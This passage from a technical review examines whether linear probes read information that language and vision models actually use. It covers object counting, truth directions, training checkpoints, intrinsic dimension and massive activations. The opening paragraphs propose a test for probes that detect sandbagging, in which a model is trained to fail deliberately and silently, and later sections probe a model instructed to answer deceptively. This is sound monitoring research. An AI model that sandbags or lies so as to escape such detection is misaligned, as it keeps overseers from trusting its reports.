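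*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. This supports the paper's conclusion that the probes relied on vocabulary. But a probe that had only lost its information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probe ranked harmless requests above malicious ones more than 90 per cent of the time, so reversing its output would give an AUROC above 0.90. The hidden states therefore still separated the two kinds of request very well, perhaps because removing the words had changed each kind differently.

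A better test of a sandbagging probe would compare a model's deliberate mistakes with its honest ones. Researchers could record which questions in a dataset the model answers correctly, then train it to fail on the whole dataset without saying so. Its wrong answers to questions it used to get right would be deliberate, and the rest would mostly be honest errors. Both kinds would have the same format. A probe might still succeed by detecting whether the model knows the answer, so researchers would also need to train a probe on the original model, which knows the same answers but does not sandbag. They would have evidence of detecting something about sandbagging itself only if the probe trained on the sandbagging model did better.

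## Object counts and truth values: information that is readable but not used

Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use a property, even when a probe reads it with no help from clues in the text. A feature can also determine the output even though no linear probe can find it.

A network trained to count objects in images provides the clearest example of readable information that has no effect. The evidence for truth is mixed. Directions that separate true statements from false ones often affect a language model's answers, but a probe's accuracy does not reliably predict the size of the effect. Studies that find no effect are hard to interpret because the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the hidden state.

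### Two toy networks

Suppose a network takes coloured shapes as input and outputs their colour. Its hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The output weights are (3, 0), so the output is three times the first number and doesn't depend on the second.

| Input | Hidden state | Colour probe, *w* = (1, 0) | Shape probe, *w* = (0, 1) | Output |
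|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Red square | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Both probes are right every time, but only colour affects the output. Steering along (0, 1) does not change the output at any strength, and neither does deleting the second number.

Steering can still lead to a wrong conclusion about this network. Suppose that in the examples used to find the shape direction, 90 per cent of circles are red and 90 per cent of squares are blue. The first number then averages 0.8 for circles and −0.8 for squares, so the difference in means for shape is (1.6, 2). Adding this vector raises the output by 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, most of the gap of 6 between red and blue, so shape would appear to matter even though the network doesn't use it.

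In a second network, the hidden state consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1. The feature of interest is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The next layer computes max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*), which equals the exclusive-or, so this feature determines the output.

No linear probe can reliably decode the XOR of the two coordinates. A probe's scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same sum as its scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b*, so it cannot give the first two positive scores and the other two negative ones. It can classify at most three of the four points correctly. Both classes also have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference-in-means direction is zero and cannot be used for steering, even though changing *x* alone always changes the output.

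### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and causality in both directions in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An extra classification token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image and feeds the final classifier.

The network had 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Huang and Chang trained it to count between one and ten black shapes, each filling either one patch or a row of three. They used 1,000 images, and the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on both the training and test sets.

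At each layer, they trained one linear probe to read the count from the hidden state of a randomly chosen object patch and another to read it from CLS. They also patched hidden states between pairs of images. In the basic pair, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches: probe accuracy | Low | Rising but still imprecise | Above 90% |
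| Object patches: effect of patching on the count | Yes, when it adds or removes an object | Yes, even for an object present in both images | None |
| CLS: probe accuracy | Low | Rises above 90% | Above 90% |
| CLS: effect of patching on the count | None | None | Changes the answer to match the source image |

The early results are easy to explain. Patching in the rectangle's hidden states adds an object, so the answer changes from 1 to 2.

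The middle-layer results are more surprising. Huang and Chang took the square's hidden state from the two-object image and put it in the same position in the image with only the square. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Because both images contained the square, its hidden state must have carried information about the rest of the image. The network used that information even though the probe read the count poorly.

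But the probes had a harder task than the patching test. They had to choose among ten counts, whereas patching only had to switch the answer between one and two. A hidden state could clearly encode whether there is another object in the image without distinguishing seven objects from eight. The probes also had only about 750 training images, fewer than the number of dimensions. A probe trained to distinguish one object from two would show whether the information was really hard to read.

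Results from images with more objects suggest that no single patch carries the whole count. Replacing the hidden states of a lone rectangle with those of the rectangle in a three-object image raised the model's answer from 1 to 2 at two layers, but never to 3. In a four-object version, the rectangle's hidden states raised the answer to 2, and those of the rectangle and one square raised it to 3. Adding a second square's hidden state never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

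Huang and Chang suggest, in what they call a preliminary account, that attention gradually moves the count from the object patches to CLS. In the early layers, each patch mainly represents what it contains. By the middle layers, CLS already holds a fairly accurate count, but the object patches also hold weak traces of the total, which attention is still moving into CLS. In the final layers, this transfer appears to stop, so changing the object patches no longer has an effect.

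If they are right, the middle-layer result for CLS does not show that the network ignores the count stored there. Suppose researchers take a CLS state that represents two objects and insert it while the network processes an image with one. The object patches still represent one object, and later layers keep copying information from them into CLS, which could correct the inserted count. Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the patches to CLS after the swap. If the answer then changed to 2, the stored count would have been enough on its own to change the answer.

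The result for object patches in the final layers is much more secure. The classifier takes only CLS as input, so nothing in an object patch can affect the answer after the last attention step. A probe can still decode the count from these patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, and background patches also contain it by this stage. This is likely because each layer applies the same weights at every position, so the operation that gathers the count at CLS probably also gathers it at other positions, where it isn't used.

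### Truth directions

Language models sometimes produce statements that their hidden states seem to represent as false, so a reliable truth probe could help detect lies. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple statements, such as claims that a city is in a particular country. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the hidden states for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the first two principal components.

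Earlier truth probes had often failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that they were detecting something other than truth. For example, a probe that detected the close association between "Paris" and "France" would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in probes trained on simple affirmative statements. The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

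In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler designed a truth probe that handles negation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe uses regression to predict the hidden states from two labels, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether it is affirmative or negated. The part of the hidden state associated with the truth label gives the truth direction.

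Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use such directions. They gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the meanings of Spanish words, asked whether each was true, and shifted the hidden states along directions learned from other text. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it made the model as confident that false statements were true as it was for true ones, or the reverse.

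| Text used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Statements about cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

When trained on truth data, the two methods classified the Spanish statements with about equal accuracy but affected the model very differently. The gap for directions learned from cities was small in the 70-billion-parameter model.

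Part of the gap in the smaller model comes from how Marks and Tegmark chose the size of each shift. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same probe score as the average true one. For a logistic probe, the scaled vector is the projection of the difference in means onto the probe's direction. This projection is never longer than the difference in means, so the logistic probe produced a smaller shift. Most of the change in the model's answers came from the part of the difference that this probe left out.

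The last row of the table shows that successful steering does not establish what a direction represents. The training text for that row contained no factual claims, only passages that ended in a likely or an unlikely token. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance at classifying truth on some datasets, yet the difference-in-means direction strongly affected the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because true statements about Spanish words are also more probable text, with a correlation of 0.95. The model may have judged these statements partly by how plausible they sounded.

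A direction can also classify truth accurately but steer the model poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions that classified truth across facts, definitions, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying. The best direction was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the domain. After removing these general directions, they found others that worked in only one domain.

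They then steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and measured, in log-probability, how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one. Domain-specific directions increased this preference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are very small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer by only about 1.05. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones affect the output. But the general direction also had to detect sycophantic lies, which the factual questions did not test. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy reduced the preference even more than the general one, so including sycophancy may explain the result.

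### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a truth probe matter to the model. They applied a probe designed by Bürger's team to Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively, calling true statements false and false statements true. At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

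They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the hidden states into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is still far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that both rankings shared changed 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random features changed 1 per cent. The probe's score, however, shifted much more when they removed the probe-only features than when they removed the shared ones. Removing 54 shared features changed 27 per cent of the answers.

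Removing the probe-only features still changed six times as many answers as removing random ones. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

The study's other results suggest that the model does use what the probe reads, although the title implies otherwise. Removing the entire truth direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers. Tiwari and colleagues also removed 16 features chosen by how much they contributed to the probe's score, taking into account how strongly each one was active. This changed 17.6 per cent of the answers and shifted the probe's score more than removing any other set did. The features that the probe mainly relied on in practice were therefore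 also important to the model.

The weaker result came from ranking features only by their alignment with the probe. That ranking favours features that would strongly affect the probe if they were active, even if they rarely are. The researchers acknowledge that the problem is with this use of the probe's weights, not with probes in general.

It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth or only make the model more likely to answer "True". In one test of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before the researchers removed anything. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so between 70 and 74 of those 86 statements were true.

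This would make sense if the features had been providing evidence that these statements were true. But the instruction to lie already pushes the model towards "False" on true statements, so its answers to them may have been easier to change, and a general push towards "False" could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with instructions to answer honestly would help distinguish these explanations, because the instructions would no longer push the model towards "False" on true statements.

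### Readable from the first checkpoint

If a model learns to represent information before it learns to use it, a probe should succeed earlier in training than steering does. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies (checkpoints) saved at many points during training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

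The probes decoded the correct answer label in four kinds of controlled answer-format task, not the truth of statements. Some of these tasks tested whether a model could ignore distracting cues or override a learned bias towards one answer. At every model size, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint, when the models' own answers were much less accurate. In the largest model, the output scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.524 at step 1,000, rising to 0.909 by the end of training.

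Xun steered each model along the probe's direction and compared the effects with those of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance. In four of the five that did, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering made the answers worse. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

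Xun concludes that models represent information long before they use it. A comparison with an untrained model would better test whether training had created this information. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a linear probe could read a simple property of the input from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. If the answer label in Xun's tasks was closely related to something simple in the prompt, the probes could have succeeded at step 1,000 for the same reason.

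The results at late checkpoints are also hard to explain as a failure to use the answer. By the end of training, the largest model usually favoured the right answer, so it must have used some information in its hidden states to do so. Steering along the probe's direction may have had no effect because the model used a different direction, or because the steering was too weak.

Each push at the standard strength had a length of 1. In the largest model, the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so the same push went from about 26 times the typical size to less than half of it. Xun reports that other strengths had no effect either, which makes a weak push a less likely explanation for the lack of effect. But the measurements were less precise in larger models. The noise level was 0.029 in the second-largest model and 0.033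 in the largest, while no effect in the study exceeded 0.016.

Xun also divided each effect by the typical size of the component and found that the ratio stayed below 0.11 per cent. Xun interprets this as a sign that later layers use the information less and less. But the ratio falls whenever the component grows, even if later layers respond to each unit of change as before.

A replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo 2, found the same pattern with smaller effects. Xun had decided in advance to rate any replication on fewer than three model sizes as "weak". Tests of the study's two preregistered hypotheses, about when steering would begin to work, were both inconclusive. The results are therefore good evidence that an accurate probe may not give a useful steering direction, but weak evidence about when models start to use what they represent.

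### Features that dominate the geometry

The 2024 experiments by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann show that the largest differences between hidden states may not reflect what matters most to the task. Most studies of processing modes begin by looking for these differences.

Researchers trained a small network to report two features of a 32-digit binary input at once, with one output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one digit. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which extends exclusive-or to four digits. The network learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs.

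In the last layer before the output, however, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature only about 5 per cent. In a plot of the first two principal components, the hidden states formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. Someone looking at the plot would have no reason to suspect that the network was computing the hard feature.

A later layer can compensate for a weak signal by giving it a larger weight. Suppose two features *a* and *b* each take the value 1 or −1, and the hidden state is (3*a*, *b*). The first feature accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, but if the output weights are 1/3 for 3*a* and 1 for *b*, both features affect the output equally.

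Lampinen and colleagues identified two main reasons for the imbalance. The first is that networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. A network can compute exclusive-or as "*x* or *y*, but not both", or as "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*", and these leave different intermediate results in the hidden state. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every combination of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

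The same imbalance can make hidden states look similar in networks that compute different features. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on both the easy and the hard feature had hidden states very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy one. Its hidden states were very different from those of a network trained only on the hard feature, although it computed that feature just as well.

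A network could therefore switch between processing modes based on a feature that is barely visible in a plot of its hidden states. A linear probe might still find that feature, but researchers would have to know which label to train it on.

### What later layers can read

Linear probes do have a theoretical justification. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* argues that any feature later layers read through a linear map must occupy the same subspace in every context. If a later component reads a feature from the hidden state *h* as *w·h*, two hidden states that give the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*. A probe can then use the same *w* to read the feature.

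The paper tested the idea by replacing the usual linear output of a two-layer transformer with a small non-linear network. The task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. The model was about 95 per cent accurate, but a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20 per cent of the answers right. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded. The non-linear output allows the model to store the answer in other ways, whereas a linear output requires it to be linearly readable just before the output.

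The theorem's definition of a feature requires that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem does not show that networks use only such features. In the exclusive-or network, the next layer first computes *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*. Both are linear, so a probe could read either one, but the exclusive-or itself appears only after the non-linear step. The paper acknowledges a similar limit for the part of attention that determines which positions to read from, because that part depends on products of two hidden states.

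In principle, what a network uses could differ greatly from what a probe can read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result affects the final answer, but each one looks meaningless to anyone without the key. They point out that such computation is usually too slow to be practical, which may be one reason neural networks tend to store information in simpler forms.

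If a linear probe cannot read a label, that is therefore some evidence that the network does not use it. This evidence is strong just before a linear output, where any information that determines the answer should be linearly readable. It is weaker in earlier layers, where the network may hold only the information it will later combine to compute the label.

### When an intervention has no effect

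An intervention may fail to change the output because the network holds the same information in several places. Suppose three hidden states each hold a 1 or a −1, and the output follows the majority. If all three hold 1, changing any one to −1 does not change the output, even though each contributes to it. Something similar may have happened in the counting network's middle layers, where both CLS and the object patches carried information about the count.

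The probe may also have found a bad direction. In ordinary regression without a penalty, *Pretty Linear Liars* shows that the weight a probe gives to each principal component is the component's covariance with the target divided by its variance. With a penalty of strength λ and *n* examples, the weight becomes

*w* = covariance / (variance + λ/*n*).

Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a covariance with the target of 5, and a second has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.01. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.05 and 1, so the probe points mostly along the second component, even though that component hardly varies and its small covariance with the target may be due to chance. If λ/*n* is 1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.01, and the probe points mostly along the first component.

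The paper tested this on the birth years of famous people in Llama 2 7B. The researchers took one person's hidden state, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. With the unpenalised probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a suitable penalty it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to change the output. Earlier work had shown that some direction for birth year affects this model, so the first result was a failure of the probe, not evidence that the model ignored birth years.

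A probe can predict well on new data even when its direction works poorly for steering. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the penalised probe's error on held-out examples, but steering along its direction still had almost no effect. The theory covers only probes that predict a continuous quantity, so it is less clear how far the same problem affects classifiers such as Xun's.

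Strong interventions can cause the opposite mistake. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a large change to one feature may overwhelm the contributions of others, so researchers may think they have found the only mechanism when there are several. Suppose a model normally uses both recall and calculation to answer a question. A large enough change to the recall components could determine the answer by itself, and the researchers might never look for the components that calculate.

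## Phases of processing across a network's layers

A network could also have different processing modes at different depths, so that every input goes through all of them in sequence. For example, early layers might work out what a text means, and later layers might use that meaning to predict the next word. Researchers compare different layers on the same text, so differences in vocabulary or format, which weakened most of the earlier cases, cannot explain what they find.

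Each layer has its own weights, so in a trivial sense every layer works differently from the next. A claim of phases needs evidence that one group of consecutive layers does one kind of work and the next group does another. The main geometric evidence is that the intrinsic dimension of hidden states rises in the middle layers and their entropy falls in many of the same layers. Several groups have found each pattern. But most of the fall in entropy comes from a single token with an enormous hidden state, and neither pattern shows that the network works in distinct phases.

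### A peak in intrinsic dimension

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured intrinsic dimension at each layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The researchers took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and a broad mixture of text) and split them into samples of 10,000. They kept only the hidden state at the last token of each passage.

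Their estimator extends the two-neighbour method of Facco and colleagues. It compares the distance to a point's *k*-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its 2*k*-th, so *k* = 1 gives the original method. A larger *k* makes the estimate less sensitive to noise at very short distances. They tried a range of *k* values and chose one, usually about 32, near which the estimate barely changed. This deals with much of the original method's scale problem.

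In all five models the dimension was in the tens, far below 4,096, and it peaked in the middle of the network. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak appeared near the end, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo.

Two controls show that the peak depends on what the models have learned. When the researchers shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into passages, the dimension stayed low at every layer, although the words and their frequencies were the same. In Pythia's checkpoints, the peak was absent at the start of training and grew as training continued.

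Later studies found similar patterns. *Tracing the complexity profiles* applied the original two-neighbour method to 100-word Wikipedia passages and found a mid-layer peak in every model it tested.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also reports a second, late peak in some of them. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of 19 to 22 dimensions in six smaller models, although their hidden states contained 768 to 2,048 numbers each.

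### What changes at the peak

To find out whether the peak marks a change in what the layers represent, Cheng and colleagues compared layers by a measure called information imbalance. It tests whether passages that are close together in one layer, A, are also close together in another, B:

Δ(A→B) = (2/*N*²) Σ *r*ᴮ(*i*, *j*),

where the sum runs over each passage *i* and its nearest neighbour *j* in A, and *r*ᴮ(*i*, *j*) is the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i* in B. There are *N* such pairs, so Δ is the average rank multiplied by 2/*N*. With 10,000 passages, an average rank of 10 gives Δ = 0.002. If closeness in A has nothing to do with closeness in B, the average rank is about 5,000 and Δ is about 1.

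The measure can differ from A to B and from B to A. Suppose A represents the topic and tense of a passage, while B represents only its topic. Neighbours in A then share a topic, so they are also close in B, but neighbours in B may differ in tense and be far apart in A.

The imbalance from each layer to the first layer was highest around the dimension peak, so passages that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the peak layers represent something more abstract than the surface of the text. But some of this change is unavoidable, because before attention brings in context, a passage's nearest neighbours are those that end in similar words, and any layer that uses the other 19 tokens will rearrange them.

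Comparing the models is more informative. Around the peak layers, the same passages tended to have similar neighbours in different models, with Δ below 0.1 in both directions for some pairs of layers. The peak layers therefore represent something common to several separately trained models, though the researchers note that models' representations can also be similar outside the peak.

Probes gave some idea of what processing happens around the peak in dimension. As the dimension rose, small non-linear probes became less accurate at identifying a sentence's length and the particular words in it. Probes for swapped words, clauses in the wrong order and out-of-place words reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there.

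These results are good evidence that information about grammar and meaning becomes readable around the peak. They are weaker evidence for a separate phase, because accuracy mostly stayed high after the dimension fell. The models can apparently keep this information without a high dimension. The phase's borders also depend partly on how the researchers defined them. They placed the end of each peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, and any smooth hump has one, however gradual the change. The same question applies to the borders of the band of layers that researchers describe as a workspace in Claude.

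Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error (*p* = 0.01). But the 15 data points came from five models, each tested on three collections, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value would normally indicate. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link, and propose testing for one by removing layers or restricting their dimension.

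### The peak and the brain

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) interpret the peak as a border between abstraction and prediction. They used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. For each layer of a language model, they trained a linear regression to predict brain activity from the model's hidden states for the same words.

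Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.96 across three sizes of OPT and one of Pythia. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and from about that layer onward the error in predicting the next word from the hidden states fell sharply. Cheng and Antonello conclude that the earlier layers compose the meaning of the text and the later ones use it to predict what comes next. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

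The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring layers have very similar hidden states, so a few dozen layers provide far fewer than a few dozen independent observations. Two quantities that both rise and then fall with depth will also correlate strongly even if they have little to do with each other. In Pythia, however, the two peaks moved during training and settled at the same layer, 13, so the link is probably not an accident of layer position. But a layer that represents more features of a text gives the regression more information, so it could predict brain activity best without marking a switch from one kind of processing to another.

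A different group, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), extended this work to vision in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*. They ran captions of 906 photographs through language models and used the hidden states to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, as recorded in scans of eight people looking at photographs. In the two best models, predictions were most accurate in the layers just after the last phase of high dimension.

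This broadly fits the earlier result, but when a model has several high-dimensional phases, researchers have some choice about which one to call the border. Both models were also text embedders, fine-tuned to represent the meaning of whole texts, so a switch to next-word prediction is a less natural explanation for their later layers. They may still retain some structure from earlier training.

Bavaresco and colleagues also tested whether photographs that produced similar brain activity had captions with similar hidden states. For face and body areas, the match was best soon after the high-dimensional phase. For place areas, it was best much later, at layer 31 rather than 24 in one model. A single border between abstraction and prediction does not explain this difference.

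### The compression valley

Other researchers have found what looks like the opposite pattern. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread in hidden-state space. They found that this spread falls in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, forming a "compression valley". *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar high-low-high pattern in Qwen3-4B.

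The measure is matrix-based entropy. Researchers stack the hidden states of a prompt's *T* tokens into a matrix *X*, with one row per token. They then find a set of perpendicular directions, the first of which captures as much of the rows' total squared length as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The squared singular values σ₁², σ₂², … are the amounts captured. If *pⱼ* is the share captured by direction *j*, the entropy is

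*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*.

If 20 hidden states are perpendicular and equal in length, each of their 20 directions has a share of 1/20, so the entropy is log 20, or 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all 20 point the same way, one direction has the entire share and the entropy is zero.

Skean and colleagues explain the valley as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers discard irrelevant detail and keep what is useful. As evidence, they report that hidden states from intermediate layers usually outperformed those from the last layer on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, depending on the model.

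### One very long hidden state

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found a much simpler cause, called massive activations. In the middle layers of most large language models, a few numbers in the first token's hidden state become thousands of times larger than usual. This token is often a special marker for the beginning of the text and has no meaning of its own.

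The same layers usually contain attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can read from must sum to 1. If none of those tokens has useful information for the head, it can put most of the weight on the first token, whose contribution is close to zero.

In six models, the first token's length jumped, the entropy fell and attention sinks appeared at about the same depth. The entropy result follows from a short calculation. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's hidden state *x*₀, and let *R* be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the most that any single direction can capture, so it is at least as large as the amount captured by the direction of *x*₀. That direction captures all of *M*, plus whatever part of the other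 hidden states lies along it:

σ₁² ≥ *M* + Σ ‖*xᵢ*‖² cos² θᵢ ≥ *M*,

where θᵢ is the angle between *xᵢ* and *x*₀, and the sum covers every token except the first. The total squared length is *M* + *R*. Writing *c* for the ratio *M*/*R*, the first direction's share is therefore

*p*₁ ≥ *M*/(*M* + *R*) = *c*/(*c* + 1).

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and *c* = 100. If the other 19 hidden states have equal lengths, the first is √1900, or about 44, times as long as each of them. Its direction captures at least 100/101 of the total, or 0.990. The entropy is highest when the remaining 0.0099 is spread evenly over the other 19 directions, which gives

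*H* ≤ −0.9901 log 0.9901 − 0.0099 log 0.0099 + 0.0099 log 19 ≈ 0.010 + 0.046 + 0.029 = 0.085 nats.

The maximum entropy for 20 tokens is 3.0 nats, so one long hidden state removes at least 97 per cent of it. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the bound that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derived this way.

This result undermines the bottleneck explanation, because the entropy can fall sharply without any loss of information. If the first of 20 perpendicular hidden states of equal length becomes 44 times longer, the entropy falls from 3.0 to 0.085 nats. The other 19 are unchanged, so a probe could read the same information from them as before.

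The compression may also have little effect on what the layers compute. In most current models, each part of a layer first rescales the hidden states at all positions to a similar length, a step called normalisation, and then applies its learned weights. Rescaling the 20 hidden states in the example to equal length would bring the entropy back to 3.0 nats. A more relevant test of the bottleneck would leave out the first token, or measure entropy after normalisation.

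### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by ablation. A transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In LLaMA3 8B, they deleted only what the feed-forward part of layer 0 adds to the first token.

The first token's length then stayed within about twice that of the others. The share of heads with an attention sink on the first token fell from 85–100 per cent to zero, and entropy remained near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The unit is uncertain, because the plots are labelled as normalised entropy, and on that scale 0.5 would be half the maximum. If the unit is bits, 0.5 is still very low, since a 100-token prompt could reach 6.6, and some other source of compression, such as a direction shared by many tokens, would remain.

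The ablation shows that this one contribution is necessary for both the deep valley and the sinks in LLaMA3 8B. The effect on entropy was predictable from the calculation, but the effect on attention was not, so the attention result is more informative. It is also less general; the researchers report that in some models the sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered. When they capped the massive activation in Pythia 410M, tighter caps generally weakened the attention sinks, but less predictably than they raised the entropy.

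Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to the feed-forward part of one layer in each model they studied. In Qwen3-4B it was layer 7 for both mathematics problems and stories, and for inputs of both 10 tokens and more than 1,000. These enormous values then mostly stayed in the residual stream because nothing cancels them until near the end of the network.

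The layer was layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the earlier ablation worked at layer 0 in the closely related LLaMA3 8B. These results may be compatible, since removing a small early contribution could prevent a large jump later. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, however, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to ablate several layers to remove the compression entirely.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the first token produces massive activations and attracts unwanted attention weight. With no earlier tokens to read from, it can attend only to itself, so attention processes it the same way in every prompt. This pushes its hidden state towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously. In seven models, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Normalisation then turns the amplified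 hidden state into nearly the same vector every time, which gives attention heads a stable target for the unwanted weight.

They also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation, and found that attention sinks do not need massive activations:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Heads with sinks | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
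| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on attention queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Conversely, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a change to the attention formula that removes the sinks but leaves the massive activations. The two are therefore separate phenomena, although they occur together in standard models. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. This order fits the idea that massive activations help to produce sinks where both occur.

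### Why the peak and the valley can share layers

A rise in dimension and a fall in entropy sound contradictory, but they describe different sets of points.

| | Intrinsic dimension | Entropy within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
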